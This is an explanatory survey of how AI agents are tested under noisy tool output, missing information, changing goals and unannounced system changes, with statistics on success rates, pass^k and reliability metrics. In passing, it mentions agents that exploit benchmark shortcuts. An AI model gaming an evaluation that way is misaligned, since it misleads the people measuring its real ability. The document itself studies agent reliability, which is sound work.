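# Testing AI agents under noise, missing information and changing requirements

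## What does an ordinary agent test leave out?

AI agents are language models that work towards a goal by calling tools and reading the results over many steps. Developers compare them by running each agent on the same set of tasks and reporting its success rate, the share of tasks it completes. In most of these sets, the instructions are complete, the tools work, and the goal and rules stay the same until the agent finishes. A smaller group of tests, mostly from 2025 and 2026, deliberately removes one or more of these conditions to measure how an agent copes with a garbled reply from a tool, an incomplete instruction, a user who changes her mind, or software that was changed without notice.

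The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires the language model to direct its own process and tool use. A fixed script that consults a language model at two points could count as an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's. Testing such a script's ability to adapt would make little sense, because the model has no choice about what to do next.

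### Rebooking a flight

For example, an airline might use an agent to handle ticket changes. A customer holds a ticket from Boston to Chicago for 12 May and wants to travel on the afternoon of 14 May instead, for at most $100 more. A language model produces only text, so the agent needs tools, which are functions it can call to look up a booking, list the flights for a route and date, and change a booking. When the model writes a tool call, the program around it, called the scaffold or harness, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The scaffold also supplies the agent's memory and standing instructions, such as a rule that the cheapest tickets can't be changed.

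One full attempt at the task is called an episode, and the record of everything the agent did and read is called the trajectory. A second language model, called the user simulator, usually plays the customer from a written brief. At the end, a grader, which can be a person, another language model or a program, decides whether the episode succeeded. This customer-service setting comes from tau-bench, a 2024 test suite in which a program compares the airline's final database with the one a correct rebooking would produce.

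In the clean condition, nothing goes wrong. The agent looks up the ticket, requests the flights for 14 May and receives all six. Two leave in the afternoon, and one of those costs $80 more. The agent books it and confirms the change.

A disturbance is any deliberate departure from this condition. Suppose that the list tool returns only the first four flights, with no sign that two are missing, and that both afternoon flights are among the missing two. An agent that takes the list at face value will politely tell the customer that no afternoon flight exists. This is noise, which covers anything that corrupts, garbles or pads what the agent reads. (Where testers make tools fail on purpose, usually with a set probability per call, the practice goes by the name of fault injection.)

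Even when the tools work perfectly, the instructions may lack information that the task needs, which is called underspecification. For example, a customer might ask for "a later flight" without giving the date. The agent ought to ask for it, but may guess instead. Some guesses will be right, so a grader that checks only the final database will sometimes reward guessing.

In another episode, the customer gives every detail, but after the agent has found her flight, she writes that her meeting has moved to Detroit. This goal shift makes the list of Chicago flights useless, but her price limit and preference for an afternoon departure presumably still apply. If the agent has already changed the ticket, it also has to undo that change.

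Finally, the airline renames a field in its booking system from "departure date" to "travel date", and nobody updates the description that the agent reads. A call that worked yesterday now returns an error or, worse, books a default date because the system ignores the old field name. Unannounced change like this is called drift, and it can affect the tools, the rules of the environment or the agent's own abilities.

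### What the agent cannot see

The partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model, helps to distinguish these cases, which all look like "things going wrong". *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the model from operations research into AI. The world is in some state $s$ that the agent cannot see directly. The agent takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives an observation $o$. In the notation of *Partial Observability* (Sutton and Barto), $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, $O(a,s',o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. For the airline agent, the state includes every seat on every flight and what the customer really wants. The observations are her messages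 and the results of tool calls.

Since the agent cannot see the state, the best it can hold is a belief, which Rodriguez, Parr and Koller define as a probability distribution over the underlying states. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') \propto O(a,s',o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

Under this rule, an agent predicts what state the world is probably in after its action, then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. A language model does not do this calculation explicitly, but the rule is still a useful standard for what a careful agent would conclude.

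In the truncated list example, with invented numbers, the agent starts out 70% confident that a suitable afternoon flight exists, and the tool drops all afternoon flights in one call out of ten. If the list arrives without any afternoon flights, the chance that a suitable one exists falls to 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3), or about 19%. An agent that assumes the tool is perfect would put it at zero. If faults occur independently on each call, a second list without afternoon flights lowers the chance to about 2%, so repeating the call is a good check. But if the tool always cuts the list before the afternoon, the missing flights are not evidence, so the agent should stay at 70% however often it repeats the call, and only a different query will help.

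Noise is a property of the observation function $O$. When a date is missing, $O$ can be perfectly accurate, but the agent has not yet read anything that bears on the date. Its belief stays spread over many possible dates until it takes an action, such as asking, that produces the right observation. Drift changes $T$ or $O$ while the agent keeps reasoning with the old versions, so it can grow steadily more confident in something false. A goal shift changes $R$.

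Noise, missing information and drift are treated separately here because they need different remedies. A second call helps against random noise but does not supply a missing date, and asking the customer will not reveal the new name of a database field. The boundaries between the three are not mathematically fixed, since a theorist can include the current rules and the current goal in the hidden state and so treat drift as missing information.

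Robustness, resilience and adaptability are different ways of coping with these conditions. Robustness means keeping up performance while a disturbance is present: the agent finds the list suspiciously short, searches again by time of day, and books the right flight. Resilience is broader, and means losing little when disturbed and recovering afterwards. An agent that books a morning flight because of the short list, then spots the mistake in the confirmation and corrects it, has recovered but was not robust. Adaptability means changing behaviour to suit new conditions, within one episode or across many, as when an agent meets the renamed field once and uses the new name for the rest of the day. Improving one of these does not always improve the others. For example, a scaffold that repeats every failed call three times makes an agent more robust to random faults but no more adaptable.

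### Tests with dials, 1990 to 2026

Researchers were discussing such tests long before language models. On 25 June 1990, NASA's Ames Research Center held a one-day workshop on benchmarks (standard tasks for comparing systems) and metrics for "intelligent agents". Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991), in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, describe such an agent as a collection of sensors, computers and effectors, whose effects on the world feed back to its sensors. This description fits the airline agent well if tool results take the place of sensors and tool calls the place of effectors. Their list of task attributes includes all four kinds of disturbance, at least in outline: the reliability of sensors, whether the task specification is complete at the start, whether the agent can receive new goals while working, and whether the world changes independently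 of the agent's actions.

At the workshop, Martha Pollack of SRI International presented slides titled "Tunable Benchmarks for Agent Evaluation". Her example was Tileworld. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes it as a simulated robot in a simulated world, both with many adjustable parameters. The robot pushes tiles across a grid into holes and scores points for each hole it fills. The experimenter turns "knobs" that control how fast the world changes, how unpredictable it is, how difficulty and reward vary between tasks, and how strict the deadlines are. Pollack was more interested in learning which designs suit which environments than in finding the best agent.

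Pollack's later experiment in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* compared agents that stick to their current plan with agents that stop to reconsider whenever something changes. She ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, 7,854 trials in all. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one grew as the world changed faster, reached a peak, and then shrank. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings, so a test fixed at either extreme would have suggested that commitment made no difference. Scores in the slowest world varied too much from trial to trial, because an agent could sometimes complete everything, while both agents failed at nearly everything in the fastest world.

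Objections to such tests also came early, and they still hold up. In a position paper that Drummond and colleagues reprint, David Chapman complained that experimenters add randomness in a simple, uniform way, whereas uncertainty in real settings has patterns that a sensible agent exploits. The tool that always cuts its list at the same place shows one such pattern. Paul Cohen and Adele Howe warned in a note that benchmarks encourage mere demonstrations of performance, and said experimenters should also measure the factors they believe cause it. A dial partly meets that complaint, since its setting is the suspected cause. Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, quotes Steve Hanks's harsher criticism that Tileworld's agents had "complete, perfect, and cost-free information about the world", and that results from it therefore might not carry over to anything more interesting.

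Automated planning then went largely the other way, towards shared, fixed sets of problems. Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, trace much of this to a 1998 competition in which five planning programs faced up to 170 problems each, written in one common language. Each problem described the initial state, the goal and the available actions, so the programs were always tested in the clean condition. The shared problems let researchers compare programs directly, and the next competition drew 16 entrants. But Howe and Dahlman cite a study of factory scheduling in which performance on the standard problems did not carry over to problems with a realistic structure.

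Developers of tests for language-model agents made much the same choice. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that runs agents through one common harness on nine existing task sets, from web navigation to customer service. The project addresses slow infrastructure, unreported costs and agents that exploit shortcuts. Solving these serious problems makes comparisons fairer, but does not by itself add any disturbance to the tests.

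Tests with adjustable settings have since come back. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) object that most evaluations assume a "clean interface", with stable rules, reliable tools and one explicit objective. Their test, from February 2026, is once again a grid. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave by a door, and it sees only a five-by-five window around itself. Up to a fifth of the cells it sees may be misread, up to a tenth of its moves fail, and it has to spend energy to see further. Hanks's complaint about free and perfect information therefore does not apply. Chapman's complaint might, because the misreadings occur cell by cell at a set rate. The conditions of the world change every 25 steps and the agent's abilities drift every 100, but the stated goal never changes.

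However, configuring a test to include a disturbance does not guarantee that the agent encounters it. For four of the five models tested, successful episodes lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, depending on the model and grid size, so most of these episodes probably ended before the first drift, at step 100.

### How far to trust a success rate

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran 50 episodes per model at each grid size. On the smallest grid, six cells by six, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 25 of them, a rate of 50%. Another 50 random maps would have given a somewhat different number, and a 95% confidence interval expresses how different. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent episodes, the usual approximation is

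$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

which here gives 36% to 64%. If one repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. The width shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so cutting the margin from 14 points to 7 takes 200 episodes. The approximation also breaks down near zero. Qwen3-235B succeeded once in 50 attempts, for which the formula gives a lower limit below 0%; a better method, the Wilson interval, gives roughly 0.4% to 10.5%.

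Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report that rankings are unstable, with different models leading at different grid sizes. These changes in the lead may well be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro led by a single episode on the smallest grid, where GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each succeeded in 24. On the eight-by-eight grid, Gemini 3 Flash overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 14 points, but the margin of error on that difference is more than 18 points either way. A map-by-map comparison could be more precise if all the models played the same maps. The evidence is stronger that GPT-5.2 did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, since its success rate fell from 48% to 26%, a drop of 22 points with a margin of error of about 18.

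Measuring the effect of a disturbance means subtracting the disturbed success rate from the clean one, and both rates carry error. Suppose the airline agent succeeds in 60% of clean episodes and 50% of disturbed ones, with 50 episodes of each. The loss is 10 points, give or take 19. It would take about 190 episodes in each condition to distinguish an observed loss of that size from no loss. The same uncertainty affects any measure computed from such episodes, including the retention ratio (the disturbed rate divided by the clean one) and pass^k (the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts).

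## Which numbers describe an agent's resilience?

Two airline agents can each complete 60% of their tasks but be very different to work with. The first completes the same 60 requests out of 100 every day and fails the same 40, so the staff soon learn which requests to handle themselves. The second has a 60% chance of completing each request, so nobody can predict which customers it will book on the wrong flight. The only way to distinguish the two agents is to run each of them on the same tasks repeatedly.

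### One success or all of them

Testers summarise repeated attempts with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Which one matters depends on the work. A programmer can let an agent write five versions of a function, run her tests and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 fairly describes what she gets. An airline can't rebook a customer five times and keep the best result, so it should care about pass^k.

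For the agent that always completes the same 60 requests, both measures stay at 60% for any k. For the agent with a 60% chance of completing each request, if its attempts are independent, pass@5 is $1-0.4^5$, or about 99%, while pass^5 is $0.6^5$, or about 8%.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so testers estimate them from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent attempts one task n times and succeeds c times. Any k of those n runs could have been the k attempts in question, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick them. Of these, $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures, which gives the estimates

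$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, and k = 3. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs. All ten include a success, because there is only one failure, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Only four of the ten avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. The result for a whole test is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

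Cubing the observed success rate of 4/5 gives 0.512. This method overestimates pass^3 on average, because lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. The counting formula is unbiased but sensitive to individual results, so a single failure in five runs lowers its estimate of pass^3 from 1 to 0.4. An estimate of 1 for pass@3 doesn't mean that three attempts will always be enough. If the true success rate is 80%, all three attempts will fail in about one of every 125 sets.

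Pass^k also should not be estimated by raising the average success rate over a whole test to the power k. That would give 8% for both airline agents, although one of them has a pass^5 of 60%. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so the true figure usually falls between these two values, and finding it requires running each task several times. A similar error can occur with systems built from several agents. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the success rates of the parts without evidence that they fail independently, since agents that run on the same model tend to fail together.

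### How much success survives

The simplest number for the effect of a disturbance is the retention ratio, the disturbed success rate divided by the clean one. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% has a ratio of 0.75. This ratio can be used to compare agents of different ability, but it doesn't show how capable each agent is. An agent that drops from 8% to 6% has the same ratio, though hardly anyone would call it resilient.

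The ratio is also unstable when clean success is low. An agent with one success in 50 clean episodes has a ratio of 0, 1 or 2 if it succeeds zero, one or two times in 50 disturbed episodes. For an agent with 40 clean successes, one more or one fewer disturbed success changes the ratio by only 0.025.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) caps the ratio of disturbed to undisturbed success rates at 1, which keeps all its scores between 0 and 1. The cap hides real gains, such as those from a paraphrase that happens to be clearer than the original instruction. It also introduces a bias. Suppose a disturbance has no effect on an agent with a 60% success rate, and the tester runs 100 episodes in each condition. By chance, the measured ratio will be above 1 about as often as below it. The cap lowers every result above 1 to exactly 1 but leaves those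 below 1 unchanged, so the capped ratio averages about 0.96 and the agent looks slightly fragile. Publishing both success rates and the number of episodes alongside the ratio avoids these problems.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Lassiter and Bent note that the field has no standard repository of measures for agents. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took twelve measures from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to show that a machine is dependable before anyone may use it. They group the measures under four headings and score each from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

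| Heading | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | How similar the runs are in their use of each type of action |
| | Action order | How similar the runs are in their sequence of actions |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Capped retention ratio when tools fail |
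| | Environment | Capped retention ratio when field names and data formats change |
| | Prompt | Capped retention ratio under paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | Squared error of the stated confidence, subtracted from 1 |
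| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | Average severity of rule-breaking where it occurs, subtracted from 1 |

For outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and computes its success rate $p$. The score is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \text{average of } (2p-1)^2 \text{ over all tasks}$$

A task that succeeds half the time contributes 0, and a task that always succeeds contributes 1. A task that always fails also contributes 1, because $(2\times 0-1)^2 = 1$, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. The score is meant to measure reliability separately from ability, and an agent with predictable failures is easier to manage, as the first airline agent shows. But counting consistent failure as reliability makes the score hard to interpret on its own. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at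 least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. The difference may also be partly because weaker models fail the hard tasks in all five runs.

The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run will average 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks will by chance have four or five runs with the same result. A task with four successes in five runs contributes only 0.36.

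Fault robustness is the capped retention ratio from above, with $\text{Acc}$ for the success rate and $\text{Acc}_0$ for its clean value:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

The Brier score requires the agent to rate its own work. After each task, the agent rereads its record and states its confidence that it succeeded, which the tester converts to a number $c$ between 0 and 1. With $y$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

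$$P_{\text{brier}} = 1-\text{average of } (c-y)^2 \text{ over all tasks}$$

A stated confidence of 90% carries a penalty of 0.01 if the task succeeded and 0.81 if it failed, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this one partly depends on it. An agent that always states its true average success rate, and can't tell which tasks it got wrong, scores 0.75 at a success rate of 50% and 0.91 at 90%. Its score rises because it completes more tasks, even though it is no better at recognizing its own mistakes.

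The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It uses only the Brier score for predictability and leaves out safety, so only eight of the twelve measures count towards the total. Leaving out safety makes sense because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time and behaves well otherwise would still have an excellent average.

### Fifteen models, two years

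Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that had passed a check for errors. Each model ran every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero on models that allowed it.

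For the disturbed conditions, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, fragments and abbreviations. In separate runs, tool calls failed with a probability of 0.2, or the data arrived in a different format, with "14:00:00" becoming "2:00 PM" and "flight_number" becoming "flightNumber".

Over what the researchers count as 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, so agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. They were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. Calibration improved, especially in Claude models, but discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA. An agent with good calibration but poor discrimination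 can estimate how often it fails but can't reliably identify which of its answers need checking.

Most models scored near the ceiling on the fault and environment tests, but their scores on paraphrased instructions still differed. On tau-bench, most leading models did only slightly worse when the wording changed, while on GAIA several did much worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline task allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas on the open web a slight misreading can lead an agent to an entirely different search. They also find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but have trouble with rewording.

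The agents probably saw few technical failures, which makes the result less surprising. In the published pseudocode, the code around each tool triggers a fault with probability 0.2, then automatically retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. (In the accompanying description, the agent does the retrying instead.) The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. An episode with ten calls has about an 81% chance of containing no visible error. Even an agent that gave up at the first error would have a ratio of about 0.81, so a ratio close to 1 is weak evidence that agents cope with broken tools.

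The environment test was also mild because the agent received updated descriptions along with the renamed fields, whereas the airline's booking system changed without notice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use, and that they tested only one scaffold for each set of tasks.

These ceilings also explain some of the gap between accuracy and reliability. The fault and environment scores make up two ninths of the overall score and are already near 1, so they have almost no room to rise. The low outcome consistency is better evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy, because that score had plenty of room to rise. But with only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models on tau-bench mean little.

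Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections in an appendix. One is that reliability is redundant, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is also perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence. They accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that until then two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The two airline agents described above are an example. The reply holds up well for consistency, even for nearly perfect models, because an agent with an independent 99% chance of success on each attempt has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure. The reply is weaker for the Brier score, which rises with accuracy anyway, as shown above.

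The other objection is that more reliability is not always better. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not useful. An agent that always follows the same steps is easy to audit but may adapt badly. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight, drop or reinterpret the measures to suit their purpose. That is sensible for a company choosing an agent for one job, but overall scores can't be compared if everyone picks their own weights. The measures can also penalize adaptation directly. If an agent discovers a renamed field on Monday and uses the new name on Tuesday, its score for action order goes down because its sequence of actions has changed.

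### A surface with three axes

A retention ratio covers one disturbance at one strength. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, varies the number of attempts, the wording and the tool faults together, and treats the result as a surface:

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)$$

$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)$ is the average pass^k over all tasks when the instructions are altered at level $\varepsilon$ and the tools fail at level $\lambda$. $R(1,0,0)$ is the ordinary clean success rate. Changing one variable at a time shows how much repetition, rewording or tool failure lowers the score by itself, and changing several together shows their combined effect. $\lambda$ is close to a physical quantity, the share of tool calls that go wrong, but $\varepsilon$ is not. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Gupta swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements, and at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ he adds irrelevant details,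 corrections and paraphrases. The slope of $R$ along the $\varepsilon$ axis has no clear meaning because the kind of change differs between levels as well as the amount.

The test has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran each task twice at every combination of three levels of $\varepsilon$, two levels of $\lambda$ and two scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a written review of what went wrong. He tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 480 episodes each, and ran another 320 episodes to compare types of fault, for a total of 1,280.

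Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 episodes (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the most strongly altered wording, pooled over both fault levels. These are single-run success rates, although Gupta also labels the 96.9% as a pass^2 for undisturbed runs. The drop of nearly 9 points is larger than its margin of error of about 6, if all the episodes are independent. But the 160 episodes come from 20 tasks run eight times each, so two tasks that always failed under the new wording would be enough to produce the drop.

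Gupta also claims that pass@1, the ordinary success rate, overstates reliability by 20 to 40%. His own tables don't support this. Without tool faults and with the ReAct scaffold, they give:

| Tasks | pass@1 | pass^2 | Gap in points | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Travel | 87.5% | 75.0% | 12.5 | 17% |
| Support | 91.7% | 83.3% | 8.4 | 10% |
| Shopping | 87.5% | 75.0% | 12.5 | 17% |

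The last column divides pass@1 by pass^2, the reading most favourable to the claim, but the gap still reaches only 17%. Comparing the clean 96.9% with the 84.0% that Gupta reports under altered wording and tool faults together gives 15%. The gap would presumably grow with more attempts, but Gupta tested only up to k = 2. The percentages also don't fit the number of episodes. Five tasks, two runs and three levels of wording make 30 episodes, and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 87.5%.

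His comparison of fault types also rests on little evidence. He concludes that rate limits, where a service refuses further calls for a while, do the most damage, but agents succeeded in 75 of 80 episodes with rate limits alone and 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults. The surface is a good way to organise a test, but this test is too small, and its models too old, to support many conclusions about current agents.

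### Falling and recovering

All of the scores above average over a disturbance that is present throughout. To measure recovery, a tester needs to know when the disturbance began and what happened next. Suppose the airline agent handles a long series of requests at an 80% success rate, and the booking system changes without notice. Its success rate falls to 40% and then climbs back in a straight line over the next 10 requests. The depth of the drop is 40 points and the time to recover is 10 tasks. The area between the curve and the old level combines the two:

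$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 40\times 10 = 200 \text{ point-tasks}$$

One point-task is a loss of one percentage point of success on one task, so 200 point-tasks equal two extra failed requests. An agent that falls only to 60% and stays there for the same 10 tasks also loses 200 point-tasks, but it hasn't recovered. Reports therefore need to give the depth of the drop and the recovery time along with the area.

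Engineers call this shape the resilience triangle. *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents* (Leaf, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reviews such measures and points out that resistance to a disturbance and speed of recovery are not necessarily correlated. It also lists the triangle's simplifying assumptions: that performance would have stayed constant without the disturbance, that the fall and the recovery are roughly linear, and that the fall ends before the recovery begins. The first assumption is doubtful for an agent that learns or forgets as it works. Running the same series without the disturbance solves this by providing a baseline for measuring the loss.

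Each episode yields only a success or a failure, so a tester has to repeat the whole series many times to estimate the success rate at each position on the curve. Even 50 repeats leave a margin of error of up to 14 points either way. The area can be estimated more precisely because errors at different positions partly cancel. For the example above, 50 repeats would give a margin of roughly 40 point-tasks on the loss of 200, assuming independent episodes and a well-measured starting level.

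Agents can also recover within one episode. Gupta found that ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). He attributes the difference to ReAct's simpler way of retrying, but it is within the margin of error for so few faults. Pan and colleagues would also measure the average time to detect a failure, the average time to recover from it and the success rate of rollbacks. Detection is worth measuring separately because an agent that books the wrong flight can usually fix the mistake if it notices at once, but not if the customer has already reached the airport.

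### Reaching a goal by another route

A recovery curve assumes that there is a normal level to return to. This makes sense for a power grid, or for an agent that handles a steady stream of requests. Leaf and colleagues call keeping to such a level a maintenance goal, and contrast it with an achievement goal, which an agent completes by reaching some final state. Their example is a delivery vehicle driving home through mountains. When a boulder blocks its way, it leaves the road, drops its empty containers to get up a slope, and lets air out of its tyres to escape from sand. The vehicle gets home, but a recovery curve might show it as having failed because it never returns to its earlier condition.

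Their definition therefore ignores the earlier condition. An agent running algorithm $X$ from starting state $s_0$ is resilient to a disturbance $\delta$ if

$$P(\text{goal}\mid s_0,\delta;\,t,X)\ \ge\ \theta$$

That is, the agent must reach its goal within time $t$ with probability at least $\theta$, despite the disturbance. The designer chooses both $t$ and $\theta$. This criterion can rank two agents in the opposite order from the retention ratio. With $\theta$ at 0.85, an agent whose success rate drops from 99% to 90% is resilient, while one that stays at 50% is not, although its retention ratio is 1.

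To compare agents, Leaf and colleagues define power as the highest success probability an agent reaches by a deadline. Efficiency depends on $t_{\text{sat}}$, the earliest time at which the success probability reaches $\theta$, and on the time limit $T_{\max}$:

$$F = \frac{T_{\max}-t_{\text{sat}}}{T_{\max}}$$

An agent that never reaches the threshold has an efficiency of 0.

One example is a simulated robot in a maze with two exits and a door. One or both exits may be blocked, and the door may be open or closed, which leaves seven combinations with a way out. One algorithm plans the shortest route on its map and replans when it hits an obstacle. The other, a version of Trémaux's method for solving mazes, explores and records the junctions it has visited. Both have only ten slots of memory. The planner is usually faster, but it finds no way out when both exits are blocked and the door is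 open, so its worst-case efficiency is 0. The explorer always gets out within 31 steps. With a limit of 49 steps, its worst-case efficiency is (49 − 31)/49, or 37%.

Which algorithm is better depends on the success rate and speed the designer needs. If the seven combinations are equally likely, the planner succeeds in six of them, or 86%. It is the better choice for a designer who can accept a success rate below about 85%, or who needs the robot out in fewer than 31 steps. The explorer is better for a designer who has more time and needs a higher success rate.

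The same approach would work for language-model agents, with tool calls in place of steps. A tester would report the share of disturbed episodes completed within 5, 10 and 20 calls instead of a single success rate, and readers could apply their own deadline. The efficiency score transfers less well, because an agent that peaks at 84% gets 0 when the threshold is 85%. Leaf and colleagues also count helpful changes, such as the door that opens, as disturbances, and a capped retention ratio would hide the benefit to an agent that walks through it. Their framework excludes changes of goal, such as the customer's meeting moving to Detroit.

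## How much do noisy inputs and failing tools reduce performance?

An airline agent reads the customer's messages and the results of its tool calls, and either may be wrong. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added noise to each in existing tests and measured how much the success of 24 models fell. (They count versions with and without reasoning separately, and their main table has 25 rows.) They chose five kinds of noise for each source by annotating and counting problems in a large set of logs of users talking to agents. In their examples, a customer asks how many suitcases she may take on her flight, and the correct answer is one.

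| Side | Noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguity | She doesn't say that she means her own reservation |
| | Contradiction | She thinks the answer is either one or three |
| | Redundancy | She makes the same request twice |
| | Topic drift | She also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| | Boundary probing | She asks whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable |
| Tool | Execution failure | The tool returns a "service unavailable" error |
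| | Incomplete reply | The record lacks the cabin class |
| | False reply | The record shows a first-class ticket with three bags |
| | Misleading reply | A note says that passengers often bring extra bags for free |
| | Redundancy | The record includes timestamps and log numbers |

Some of these problems are much harder to handle than others. The incomplete record still contains the answer, but an agent can discover that the false record is wrong only if a second call or another tool returns the correct one. The "contradiction" is barely a contradiction, because the customer is only unsure.

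### Noise tuned to do harm

A language model $G$ produces the noise by rewriting a clean message or tool result $x$ according to a prompt $\theta$. Wang and colleagues adjusted this prompt repeatedly, looking for the version that did the most damage to one strong reference agent:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \text{loss}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\,G(x;\theta)\big)\quad\text{while the task stays solvable}$$

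They then froze the prompt and used it for every model. This could be unfair to the reference agent, which might have been OpenAI's o3, the example they give. But on tau2-bench, one of the tests, o3 kept a larger share of its success than any other model under both user noise and tool noise. So if o3 was the reference, other models share the weaknesses that the tuning exposed. Because the noise was selected for its harm, everyday noise would presumably reduce performance less than these results show.

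An episode counts as a success only if the outcome is correct and every step is valid:

$$\text{success} = \text{outcome}\times\prod_{i}\text{step}_i$$

Each term is 1 or 0. The rule stops lucky guesses from counting, but taken literally it also excludes recoveries. An agent that accepts the false baggage record, then checks it and corrects itself, has still taken one invalid step, so the product is 0. The score therefore credits robustness but not recovery. The rule probably also widens the gap between clean and noisy scores, because it penalizes steps misled by noise, and clean episodes have no noise. Wang and colleagues don't report scores without the rule, so we can't tell how much of the drop it causes.

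The experiments used a quarter of the tasks in tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench in which the customer can also use tools, and a quarter of those in VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. They also used 500 questions from two question sets that require combining facts from several articles. These search tasks have no user, so they were tested only with tool noise. Each model attempted every task four times.

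### What the noise cost

Noise reduced the models' success rates by an average of 20.8% relative to the clean condition. GPT-5.2, for example, completed 81% of the tau2-bench tasks in the clean condition, 61% with tool noise and 72% with user noise. Dividing each noisy rate by the clean rate gives retention ratios of 0.75 for tool noise and 0.89 for user noise. Over all 25 rows of the table, the ratios on tau2-bench average 0.65 for tool noise and 0.89 for user noise. The averages are much closer on VitaBench, at 0.76 for tool noise and 0.81 for user noise.

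Wang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a model can often repair a muddled request using its general knowledge of language, but a missing or false tool result removes its only evidence about the state of the world. Another possible explanation they mention is that user simulators are hard to control, so some of the user noise may never have reached the agent in the intended form.

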